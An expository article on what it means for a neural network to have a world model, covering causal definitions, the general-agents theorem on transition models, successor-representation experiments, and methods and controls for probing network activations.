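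Neither condition shows that the network uses M. Its activations might encode sentiment in one place while f₂ reads only another. Li and colleagues call M *causally complete* if it determines the entire output, which means that some function φ₂ satisfies φ₂∘g = f₂. They think researchers may find such models in networks trained on small synthetic tasks, such as addition on a clock face, but probably never in ChatGPT. Their weaker condition concerns a single aspect of the output, A, which a function h extracts from Y. M is *causal* if

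h∘f₂ = φ₂∘g

and that aspect varies from one input to another. In the sentiment case, A is the sentiment of the text that the network writes, as judged by people. Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron at zero while the network was writing, and the text came out negative. When they fixed it at one, the text came out positive. The neuron does not determine which character comes next, so the model is causal but incomplete. Li and colleagues also cite a 2019 paper that questioned the neuron's role in prediction, though they consider its results unclear.

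Checking this equation only on ordinary inputs would not show that the neuron affects f₂'s output. Positive reviews tend to have positive continuations anyway, so a neuron that tracked positive tone could satisfy the equation even if f₂ ignored it. Li and colleagues suggest also testing activations that no input produces. Setting the neuron by hand can create such activations, because its value then no longer depends on the text.

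A world model is *local* if the equations hold only for a subset of world states, W′. For the sentiment neuron, W′ might be product reviews. Extending the claim to letters or news reports would require further tests. Li and colleagues speculate that researchers can hope to find only local models in general-purpose systems.

These conditions do not restrict how f₁ produces M. A program could store the chess position for every possible sequence of the first six moves, look up the position, and then work out the legal next moves from that position alone. Its intermediate result gives the position directly, while no comparably simple function gives it from the list of moves or from the legal moves. The position also determines the output. Under these conditions, the program has a learned, emergent and causally complete world model for those six moves, even though its first half is a lookup table.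 Li and colleagues deny that a table of move sequences is a model of noughts and crosses, but their conditions do not exclude a table that supplies a state to later steps.

They also leave out the effects of actions, because they wanted a minimal definition. It requires only that a network represent the current state, and they leave criteria for simulation to future work. A network that meets every condition has a map of the current state and uses it, but may not have a transition model, which would predict how that state changes. The sentiment neuron, for example, represents how a writer feels but not what would change the writer's mind.

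### Maps, orreries and simulators

Jacob Andreas of MIT ranks models by the questions people can answer with them. His 2024 talk, *Language Models as World Models*, uses models of the solar system as examples. A map can show how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is, along with many similar facts that nobody wrote down, but it cannot show where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank, can show that and how long it will be until the next eclipse. But its maker built the planets' orbits into the mechanism, so finding out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places would require taking it apart and rebuilding it. A full simulation of gravity can also show what would happen, but it needs much more computation, and the question is more complicated to pose.

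Andreas therefore treats being a model as a matter of degree. It depends on what questions a user can answer directly from the model and how much work the rest take. He placed language models between maps and orreries when they simply generate text, and a little higher when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps. He described edits inside a language model that changed its encoding of Sundar Pichai to make him the head of Apple, but didn't update what it encoded about Google to match. He compared this to cutting out a piece of a map and pasting it somewhere else.

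Andreas's scale differs from the three claims in how it treats actions. An orrery computes how the planets move, but its user can only turn the crank, whereas F(state, action) also takes an action as input. A network trained on films of the night sky could learn to predict the planets' movements very well without learning what any action does. Evidence that a network predicts how a scene unfolds without intervention therefore supports a weaker claim than evidence that it predicts the results of interventions.

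Mitchell set her standard near the top of the scale. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), she described the world models behind human understanding as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work" that capture causal structure and yield predictions. She considered the spatial and temporal relationships found in language models map-like. Their ability to track who is doing what in a story might count as orrery-like, but she knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulation. She also asked whether a world model would let the system using it adapt to new situations, such as a familiar game on a larger board.

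Mitchell adds that a map is useful only to someone who can read it, and that nobody knows well what does the reading inside a brain or a network. Li and colleagues' notation partly answers this for networks. The reader is f₂, the rest of the computation, and the causal condition tests whether f₂ uses M.

The word "causal" has two meanings in this debate. Mitchell's definition concerns models that represent causes in the world. But when she calls the Othello network's encoding causal, she means, as Li and colleagues do, that changing it changes the network's predictions. The sentiment neuron is causal in this second sense, but it represents nothing about what makes a customer happy. An experiment showing that an encoding affects a network's predictions is therefore no evidence that the network represents causes in the world.

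### States, rules and understanding

Ng took the Othello result as evidence that language models understand the world to some extent. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) quotes him and other researchers who link world models with understanding, and argues that a model could track objects, their states and the rules by which they change, and still lack understanding.

The main example is a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter, in which chains of dominoes that spring back up after falling form a computer that tests whether a number is prime. When someone enters 641, a certain domino never falls. In a model that tracks every domino, the only explanation is that none of its neighbours fell, and the same explanation must then be repeated for the neighbours. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, which is not a fact about the position of any domino.

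Gupta and Pruthi find the same gap in mathematics and physics. A reader can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. Someone can picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits without knowing that Niels Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. Gupta and Pruthi follow Karl Popper's account, which implies that this person does not understand Bohr's theory as a solution to a problem.

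One could reply by adding "641 is prime" to the model's states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if researchers can add a state for anything a model fails to capture, no result could count against the world-model account of understanding. This is a fair complaint about states added after a failure. It applies less to states that researchers name beforehand, because "the number is prime" can serve as M just as well as "the square is empty", and a linear probe trained to find it may fail. The examples of the proof and Bohr's theory are harder to answer by adding states, because the reader lacks a reason for the steps or the theory.

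Gupta and Pruthi's argument gives researchers a reason to treat understanding as a separate claim, not as the last step on the scale from maps to simulators. They leave "understanding" undefined and do not claim that AI models cannot understand.

### How much to demand

The best argument for a minimal definition is that researchers can test it. Each condition that Li and colleagues set can fail separately, and experimenters can say in advance what failure would look like. A state map is also useful on its own. Someone monitoring what a network registers about its surroundings needs to read the current state, whether or not the network can simulate the next one.

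Critics can object that minimal definitions let in too much, but a researcher using one must also say what M is. Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions and tended to call a lesion malignant when the picture included a ruler, because rulers were more common in its training photographs of malignant lesions. If a researcher could read "ruler present" from the network's activations and change its diagnosis by altering that value, the network might well have a causal world model by the minimal definition. It would be a model of rulers, and the mistake would be to describe it as a model of skin disease.

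A demanding definition is meant to exclude such easy positives. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, want a world model to capture the dynamics that govern a system as well as predict its future states, and cite work in which standard networks predicted accurately without capturing the underlying physics. But a definition that includes transitions can still be easy to meet. *From Tokens to States* (2026) shows that every language model that generates text token by token fits the standard formal definition of a world model. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The paper calls this transition trivial. The conditions of Li and colleagues would exclude it, because the "state" is just the input, not something the network learned. A modest definition can therefore be stricter than an ambitious one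 if it has better safeguards.

Demanding definitions also have problems. Nobody has specified how abstract or efficient a model must be to meet Mitchell's definition. She suspects that people also solve problems with a mixture of abstract models and heuristics, so a definition that allowed no heuristics might exclude people too. Some definitions rule out certain networks before any experiment. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, requires a world model to handle data from every perceptual modality, so a network trained only on text or game moves can't qualify, whatever its activations contain.

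Millière and Buckner take a middle position. They define a minimal world model as a representation whose internal relations mirror relations in the environment, in a way that the system's success depends on. A single sentiment neuron has little structure of this kind beyond an order from negative to positive. Millière and Buckner then ask, as separate and stricter tests, whether the representations form one globally coherent model of the domain and whether the system can use them "offline" to simulate futures and evaluate counterfactuals. A network can pass one of these tests and fail the other, which a single verdict on whether it "has a world model" would hide.

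A sensible choice is the weakest claim that would support the intended conclusion. A monitor that reports the robot vacuum cleaner's position needs a reliable state map. An engineer needs evidence of a transition model to trust the robot's predictions about a turn it has never made. If someone has also moved the furniture, that evidence has to cover altered conditions. Before looking at the results, the researcher should write down which facts make up M, which functions count as simple, which situations the claim covers and how close the match must be. Otherwise, if a strong claim fails its test, the researcher might substitute a weaker claim that passes and call it by the same name.

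### From animal tests to network tests

Webb's criteria for insects suggest tests for each of these claims. The matches in the table are inferred from the biological and machine-learning work; neither Webb nor Li and colleagues proposed them.

For targeting and scaling, the nearest equivalent of an effect on an animal's senses is usually an effect on the network's output. Adaptation is harder to match because a network's weights normally stay fixed after training. To test for it, an experimenter has to train the network further, or supply the new rules in its input and see whether its predictions change.

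| Test in animals | Nearest test in a network | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling out feedback: does the signal come from the command and not from the moving body? | Does the network compute the state, or can an equally simple function read it from the input? | Learned state map |
| Targeting: does the signal affect the sensory input that matters? | When an experimenter changes the encoded state, do the outputs that depend on it change while others stay the same? | Causal state map |
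| Scaling: do size and timing match the expected feedback? | Does the encoded state match the true one in detail, and do predicted next states vary correctly with the action? | State map for the first part, transition model for the second |
| Adaptation: does the effect change when movement has new consequences? | After the rules change, do predictions also improve for actions that the network has not tried under the new rules? | Transition model that works in altered conditions |
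| Pathway: can researchers trace the signal and its conversion? | Can researchers trace how the network computes the state from the input, or the next state from the current one? | State map or transition model, depending on what they trace |
| Decoupled use, which Webb does not require of a forward model | Does the network compute future states internally, and do they affect its present choice? | Model that can be run on hypothetical cases |

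## What success at a task proves by itself

Most of these network tests require looking inside the network or changing the conditions it works in. A simpler approach would be to infer from a system's success at its task that it must have a model. The strength of that inference depends mainly on how many different tasks the system can do.

### Success without a model

A program can play noughts and crosses perfectly from a lookup table. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so the board has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. Someone works out the best move for every arrangement that can occur in play and stores it in the table. The program then looks up the current arrangement and plays the stored move. The table doesn't contain the rule that three in a row wins, and it doesn't represent how the board will look after a move. The program doesn't have to predict that,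 because it reads the real board after the opponent replies.

A tic-tac-toe program that looks up its moves in a complete table will keep completing lines even if the players agree that three in a row now loses. But if it and a program that works out its moves from the rules both played under the ordinary rules, no one could tell them apart by their play. Chess has far too many positions for a complete table, so a program that plays well in positions it has never met must be doing something else. It still may not be using a model, since some simple rules also work in new cases.

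Catching a high ball in baseball may depend on such a rule. A fielder seems to need to predict where the ball will land, but a theory first published in 1968, called optical acceleration cancellation, avoids this. Suppose the ball is at height y above the fielder's eyes and at horizontal distance z, so that the tangent of its angle of elevation is y/z. Without air resistance, a ball that takes a total time T to return to eye height is at height ½gt(T − t) at time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If it is heading straight for a fielder who stands still, its distance is v(T − t), where v is its horizontal speed. Dividing the height by the distance gives

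y/z = gt / 2v

The remaining time, T − t, cancels out, so the tangent rises at a constant rate. For a ball hit from 40 metres away that stays up for 3.5 seconds, the tangent rises by about 0.43 every second. If the rise speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front. The fielder only has to keep the rise steady by running backwards or forwards, and doesn't need to estimate g, v or the landing point.

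*Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (Fink, Foo and Warren, 2009) compared optical acceleration cancellation with two other theories. One was that fielders use an internal model of physics to predict where the ball will land, and the other was that they run so that the ball's image appears to move in a straight line. All three theories predict successful catches and similar running paths for ordinary balls, so watching real games would not show which was right. In virtual reality, the researchers could make balls fly in physically impossible ways. Twelve varsity baseball and softball players wore head-mounted displays and ran freely in a space of 40 by 40 feet while the researchers tracked their heads and gloves. According to Brown University (2010), where the team did the work, the players continuously tracked the ball and ran to cancel any acceleration in its image, as optical acceleration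 cancellation predicts.

A later experiment complicates this result. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) varied gravity and ball size in virtual reality, setting each to its normal value or 10 percent above or below. When the ball was going to land in front of the participants, stronger gravity made their paths curve more, whereas the tracking rule predicted they would curve less. Giving the rule extra adjustable parameters did not remove the discrepancy.

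The results fitted a predictor that keeps re-estimating the remaining flight time:

remaining time = 2sγ̇ / (gθ cos γ)

Here s is the ball's diameter, γ is its angle of elevation, γ̇ is the rate at which that angle changes, and θ is the angle the ball spans in the fielder's view. The predictor uses the remaining time to estimate the landing point. The value of g that best fit the running paths was a weighted average, with a weight of 0.19 on Earth's gravity and 0.81 on the simulated gravity. Someone who partly assumes Earth's gravity should overestimate the remaining time when the simulated gravity is stronger than Earth's, and participants did so when they pressed a button to mark the landing.

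Aguado and López-Moliner point out that their predictor and the tracking rule are nearly indistinguishable under normal gravity, so they see no contradiction with the earlier study. That study may have ruled out a single calculation at the start of the flight without ruling out a prediction that the fielder keeps updating. However, Aguado and López-Moliner told their 12 participants to head for where they thought the ball would land, and hid the ball for the last tenth of its flight. These conditions may have encouraged prediction more than an ordinary catch does. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes another approach, which treats catching as a problem of optimal feedback control, and raises the question of how people would decide when to switch if they had several separate rules.

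Even if Aguado and López-Moliner are right, the predictor they propose is modest. Like Grush's articulated emulator, it has a separate component for each quantity, here gravity and size, but it could not predict the effect of a gust of wind. A catch alone does not show that a fielder has even this modest predictor, because a fielder who followed the tracking rule would also have caught the ball.

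Rodney Brooks built a general theory from cases where sensing can replace a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises his 1991 paper *Intelligence without representation* as claiming that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of action and perception, with no learned representation of the world. He meant this by his slogan that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again doesn't need to store what it saw, and what it sees is never out of date. The noughts-and-crosses program relies on the board in this way, and a fielder who follows the tracking rule relies on the visible ball.

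Richens and colleagues think progress in AI has largely supported Brooks, since engineers have built agents that handle many tasks without giving them an explicit model. They add that these agents may have learned implicit ones. Looking at the world again shows an agent only the results of the action it took, so an agent that must compare two routes before setting out needs some stored information about where each one leads.

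### Three agents with the same score

The form of that stored information also matters, and an agent's choices may not reveal it. Suppose an agent can start in state 1 or state 2. State 1 leads to 3 and then to 5, which gives a reward of 10. State 2 leads to 4 and then to 6, which gives a reward of 1. After plenty of practice on both routes, the agent chooses where to start. Three agents might store what they have learned in the following ways.

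The value agent stores one number for each state, the total expected payoff from that state onward. The number is 10 for states 1, 3 and 5, and 1 for states 2, 4 and 6.

The successor agent stores how often it expects to visit each state in future, and separately what each state pays. This is the successor representation, which *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* credits to Dayan. The expected visits to state s′, starting from state s, are

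M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

The term 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. The number γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later visits (it has nothing to do with the fielder's angle). E is the average over the runs that could follow under the agent's current way of choosing. The value of a state is then the payoff R of each state multiplied by the expected visits to it:

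V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over all s′

These runs are short, so γ can be 1. From state 1, the successor agent then predicts one visit each to states 1, 3 and 5, so V(1) = 0 + 0 + 10 = 10. In the same way, V(2) = 1.

The transition agent stores each link (1 to 3, 3 to 5, 2 to 4 and 4 to 6) and the payoffs. It evaluates a starting point by following the links and adding up the payoffs it would receive.

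All three agents choose state 1, however often they play. Their choices differ only if an experimenter changes something and controls where the agent learns about the change.

In one test, the experimenter swaps the payoffs, so that state 5 gives 1 and state 6 gives 10, and the agent learns this only by being placed directly in those states. The value agent corrects its numbers for states 5 and 6, but its numbers for states 1 and 2 stay at 10 and 1 because it has not travelled from them since the change, so it still chooses 1. The successor agent combines its old expected visits with the new payoffs, gets V(1) = 1 and V(2) = 10, and switches to 2. The transition agent also switches, because it follows its links to the new payoffs. *Reward Bases* makes the same point about the successor representation in general, noting that recalculating every value after a change in payoffs is trivial if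 M is already stored.

In another test, the experimenter restores the original payoffs and swaps the links instead, so that 3 leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5. The agent learns this only by starting from 3 and 4. The value agent corrects its numbers for states 3 and 4 but not for 1 and 2. The successor agent now expects to visit 6 from 3, and 5 from 4. But its expected visits from 1 are stored separately and still include 5, so it keeps choosing 1. Only the transition agent combines the old link from 2 to 4 with the new link from 4 to 5, and switches to 2.

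| Agent | What it stores | Original task | Payoffs swapped | Links swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value agent | Total expected payoff from each state | Chooses 1 | Still chooses 1 | Still chooses 1 |
| Successor agent | Expected visits, and payoffs | Chooses 1 | Switches to 2 | Still chooses 1 |
| Transition agent | Links, and payoffs | Chooses 1 | Switches to 2 | Switches to 2 |

The successor agent anticipates where it will end up, and it can use that to respond correctly to a kind of change it has never met. But it stores the result of following the links, not the links themselves. *Reward Bases* writes the whole set of expected visits as

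M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

where T contains the probability of each single step and I is the identity matrix, which counts the visit to the starting state. Anyone who has T can calculate M. The agent can also learn M directly from its own travels without ever storing T, and M then combines many steps into single totals that the agent has no means of correcting one step at a time.

M also depends on how the agent behaves. Suppose state 4 has a second exit, which leads to state 7, where there is no reward. The agent tries this exit a few times and then stops using it, so its expected visits to 7 fall to almost zero. If the experimenter then places the agent in 7 and shows it that the reward there is now 100, the successor agent will multiply 100 by almost zero and keep choosing 1. The transition agent still has the link from 4 to 7 and will switch to 2.

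An agent can pass these tests without searching through links at the moment of choice. A value agent could keep a record of its past steps and rehearse them between trials, which would carry the new payoff back to state 1 or 2. It would then switch, but only because the record contains the links in another form. The tests are better evidence of what information the agent has than of when it uses that information.

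*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that tested a version of both swaps with people. Participants first saw two sequences of three stimuli, each sequence followed by a different reward. They then saw shortened sequences that began with the second stimulus. In one condition the rewards had changed places, and in the other the third stimuli had changed places while each kept its original reward. Finally, they said which of the two starting stimuli they preferred. They had not seen either one since the change, so they had to connect what they had just learned with what they had learned earlier to answer correctly.

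*Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites work by Momennejad and colleagues and reports that people have difficulty when the transitions change, as the successor representation predicts. Momennejad and colleagues called such behaviour a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". Difficulty is a weaker result than complete failure, though, and people might use a successor representation for some choices and individual links for others.

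Researchers had traditionally taken success in either condition as a sign that people were learning from a model of the environment. If the researchers had changed only the rewards, they could have concluded that people had a transition model, when knowing how often to expect visits to each state would have been enough. Researchers could make the same mistake about a network that adapts well to new goals in an unchanged environment.

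### The good regulator theorem

The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, is supposed to establish that anything capable of controlling a system is in some sense a model of it, but Richens and colleagues argue that it establishes much less. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible (formally, one that minimises the environment's entropy) must have a deterministic policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that always gives the same action in the same situation. Conant and Ashby interpreted this policy as a model, with each action representing the state that prompts it.

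However, the policy could give the same action in every state. If keeping a valve shut produces the steadiest pressure whatever happens upstream, then a valve welded shut is an ideal regulator and, by this standard, a model of the plumbing. The noughts-and-crosses table is also a deterministic policy. Richens and colleagues do not regard such a policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

### A theorem about general agents

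Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, prove a more specific result. By a world model they mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, P(next state | state, action), and they explicitly distinguish this from a representation of the current state. Their claim is therefore about a transition model, not a state map. It concerns agents that can pursue many different goals, and it rests on these assumptions:

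- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions.
- The next state depends only on the current state and action, with probabilities that never change.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent can see the full state, and its policy is deterministic.
- For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

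The number δ is the agent's failure rate relative to an ideal agent. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals that the agent must achieve in sequence. "Go to the kitchen, then clean it, then return to the charger" has a depth of three. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer who can repair it.

Under these assumptions, someone who can observe only the agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P, with an error of at most

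|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner that tries to cross a raised door sill gets over it 80 percent of the time. For goals up to a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most √(0.32/90), or about 0.06, so the estimate must lie between 0.74 and 0.86. Other values give these limits:

| True probability | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
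|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 11 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1,001 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |

An agent with only a tenth of the ideal success rate can therefore still reveal an accurate model, if it keeps up this rate on very deep goals. But for a rare event, such as one with a probability of 0.01, the possible error is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could meet the theorem's requirements while treating the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that suboptimal agents need not learn such transitions. This matters when the rare event is a serious failure, such as a robot falling down the stairs.

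In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. The experimenter gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can beep and then get over the sill at most k times in 50 attempts, or it can flash its light and then get over more than k times. It returns to the same spot after each attempt. Its first action shows which bet it has taken, so the experimenter does not need to watch the attempts. The goal has a depth of 101, because each attempt counts as two subgoals, reaching the sill and getting the required outcome, and the opening beep or flash adds one more.

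The experimenter repeats this for every k from 0 to 50. An ideal robot flashes its light when k is small, because getting over more than k times is then the better bet, and beeps when k is large. It switches at the median number of successes, which is 40, and dividing that by 50 gives the probability, 0.8. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to switch at the same point, because switching earlier or later would mean making a bet that was too unlikely to win. With a failure rate of 0.3, it could switch at 39, 40 or 41, which would give estimates from 0.78 to 0.82. The general formula allows larger errors because it has to cover every probability and failure rate.

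The argument requires deep goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is ideal only at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to pick the action most likely to work, which it can do without any information about how likely that action is to work. A single deep goal wouldn't be enough either, because the experimenter has to compare choices across many goals.

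A simplified version of the method worked even on agents that did not meet the theorem's assumptions. These agents acted in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and they failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to achieve deeper goals. This suggests that the result can hold approximately when its assumptions are not met, at least in small environments whose states an experimenter can list.

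The theorem is consistent with the example of the three agents because those agents had only one goal, the larger payoff, and their environment had no route back from state 5 to state 1. The value agent would need a new set of numbers for each new goal. The theorem also assumes that transition probabilities stay fixed, so it does not imply that an agent could cope if someone swapped the links.

Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent can plan for any goal if it has the probabilities of the next complete state. These probabilities usually don't determine which parts of the state influence which others, such as whether the setting of a switch influences a lamp. Richens and Everitt had earlier shown that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. From these two results, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting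 to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

### Randomness and hidden states

The theorem assumes that agents act deterministically and see the full state of their surroundings, but agents often randomise their actions and rarely see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

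For agents that randomise, the guarantee holds only if the failure rate is below one half. An agent that always tossed a coin between the two bets would achieve at least half of the ideal success rate and reveal nothing. Below one half, the agent must favour the better bet when the difference between them is large enough, and the experimenter looks for the point at which its preference changes. The guarantee is also weaker than before. For the robot at the door sill, with 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error rises from about 0.06 to about 0.10.

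The extension to hidden states is harder to interpret. Surprisingly, it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof still refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. The goals also have no time limit, so the agent can move at random until it reaches the right state, and its only difficult decision is which bet to take at the start. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an ideal agent in such an environment would not need the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that penalising slow success might also make the result false. The extension therefore covers a narrower set of hidden-state problems than its title suggests.

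Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent has to handle. The number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, so the original condition is impossible to check directly, although the original proof uses only a small subset of these goals. The new proof needs only goals with at most two alternatives, such as getting over the sill r times in a row or failing s times in a row.

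### Recovering a model and using one

The main objection to reading these theorems as evidence of a model inside the agent is that the experimenter helps construct the model by comparing the agent's choices. Suppose the robot contained only a table with an action for every goal and every history up to some length. Given the 51 goals about the door sill, it would flash its light for the first 40 and beep for the other 11, and the experimenter would correctly estimate the probability at 0.8. But no entry in the table contains that number, and nothing in the robot compares entries. The theorem applies to this robot as much as to one that plans, because it does not depend on the agent's architecture or training.

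Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They write that the theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model for planning or any other purpose. They also decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows. They claim that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. This is true of the table, since whoever filled it in needed that information or an equivalent amount of experience.

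The same algorithm can recover the model an agent actually plans with, including that model's mistakes. To use it this way, the experimenter must assume that the agent has an internal model and does nearly as well as possible by that model's predictions, instead of assuming that the agent does well in the real environment. Because the experimenter has assumed that the agent has a model, the result can't be evidence that it has one.

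Richens and colleagues also say that a sufficiently capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations. This is correct if they mean activations across many inputs. For any one goal and history, though, the theorem guarantees only that the activations determine the next action. Recovering a probability requires comparing the agent's responses to many goals. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem without meeting Li and colleagues' definition, which requires a simple function that reads a fact about the world from the activations that a single input produces.

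The network's size gives a better argument for an internal mechanism. A table covering every goal of depth 101 would be impossibly large, so a network of ordinary size that met the theorem's conditions would have to produce its answers from something more compact. A transition model is an obvious candidate, because the same few probabilities can serve every goal. But this argument is not part of the theorem, and it doesn't exclude other compact methods. It also depends on showing that the network meets the conditions, which requires an estimate of the best possible success rate for each goal. A network trained only to predict the next move or token has no goals in this sense until someone gives it a way to receive and pursue them.

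Poor performance is also weak evidence against a world model. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may have learned its environment well and still fail because it makes planning errors. Their method could then miss what the agent has learned, while a probe of its activations might find it. Other behavioural tests don't require success at goals, such as checking whether the sequences a network generates fit one consistent world. To find out whether a network uses its information about transitions for look-ahead, or for anything else, researchers have to examine its computation.

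## Reading the state of the world from activations

Researchers usually look for a world model inside a network by training a probe to predict a chosen fact from the network's activations. Probes often score well, but a good score does not show that the network computed the fact, because the input may already have contained it or the probe may have learned to compute it itself.

### The procedure

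In a typical experiment of this kind, Gurnee and Tegmark (*Language Models Represent Space and Time*, 2023) looked for a map of the world inside Llama-2, Meta's family of language models.

1. Choose a fact whose true value is available from outside the network. They chose the latitude and longitude of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places, taken from a public database.
2. Collect activations. They gave the model each place name and saved the activations at the name's last token, at every layer. In the smallest model, that is 4,096 numbers per name at each layer.
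3. Train a simple probe. Theirs was linear, and they trained it with ridge regression, which penalises large weights because these tend to fit accidents in the training examples.
4. Test the probe on cases it has not seen.
5. Repeat this for each layer and compare.

They scored the probes with R², which compares a probe's squared errors with those of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of guessing the average)

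A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0. The score for places was 0.88 in the smallest model and 0.91 in the largest. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, as one would expect if the network assembles the information while it processes the name.

The test cases have to be separate from the training cases. Gurnee and Tegmark also probed for the release dates of songs, films and books, and kept all of each creator's works on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a probe could have dated a song from the singer's identity. Choosing the layer with the best test score also inflates the result, so researchers should choose the layer using other data.

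### Controls for the input, the output and the architecture

Researchers train the same kind of probe on the input to find out whether the input already held the fact. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, used prompts such as "The cup is above the table", in which one word states the relation. A probe that seems to read a spatial model might only be detecting the word "above".

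Leaving the obvious word out of a text may not stop word statistics from revealing the answer. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which other words each word tends to occur with. The stories in the test conveyed a character's emotion without naming it, and Barenholtz averaged the vectors of all the words in each short story. These averages ignore word order, but they were still enough to identify the right emotion out of 12 for 41 to 51 percent of the stories, compared with 8 percent for random guessing.

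A probe on the output tests whether the task required the network to represent the fact. Llama-2 only had to predict the next token, which does not directly require representing coordinates.

The third control is a probe on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Random weights scramble the input but often leave its information readable. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules, and its probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so training had taught it something that the probes did not detect.

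Comparing a trained network with a single untrained one isn't always enough. In tests on models of brain recordings, *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that two random versions of the same network differed by 0.03 on average, and once by 0.115. If the trained network's advantage is smaller than these differences, it could easily be luck.

### Control tasks and selectivity

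A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can memorise. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one of the same 45 labels at random and used that label wherever the word appeared. Grammar does not help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label.

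selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5. Since this larger probe could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, its accuracy is much weaker evidence of what ELMo represents.

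Selectivity can also reveal a difference that accuracy hides. These are the results for the linear probe on three representations:

| Representation | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network applied to ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe is hardly more accurate on the second layer than on the untrained network. But its control score is about ten points lower on the second layer, which suggests that it had less access to each word's identity there. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe must have relied on something the network had learned.

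The table also shows a weakness of the method. The same probe has three different control scores, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the control score measures the probe alone. The paper's own probing method appeared to be the worst of those compared when measured by selectivity, but another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite.

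The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That may be true, but the input might encode it just as well, so selectivity can't replace a probe on the input.

A control task also has to test for the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed activations from successive positions in a model's written reasoning. Success was more common at early positions than at late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One control therefore gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position.

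### Two invented examples

Suppose a network steers a robot vacuum cleaner, and a researcher trains a linear probe on one of the network's layers.

In the kitchen example, the probe reads whether the robot is in the kitchen. The input includes a floor sensor, and only the kitchen has tiles. The control task gives each sensor reading a random "yes" or "no" in the same proportions as the real labels.

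In the square example, the robot has no sensors, and its input is a list of its past moves. The probe reads which of 20 equally common floor squares the robot is on. The control task assigns a random square to each combination of the last three moves.

| Accuracy | Kitchen or not | Which of 20 squares |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 80% | 5% |
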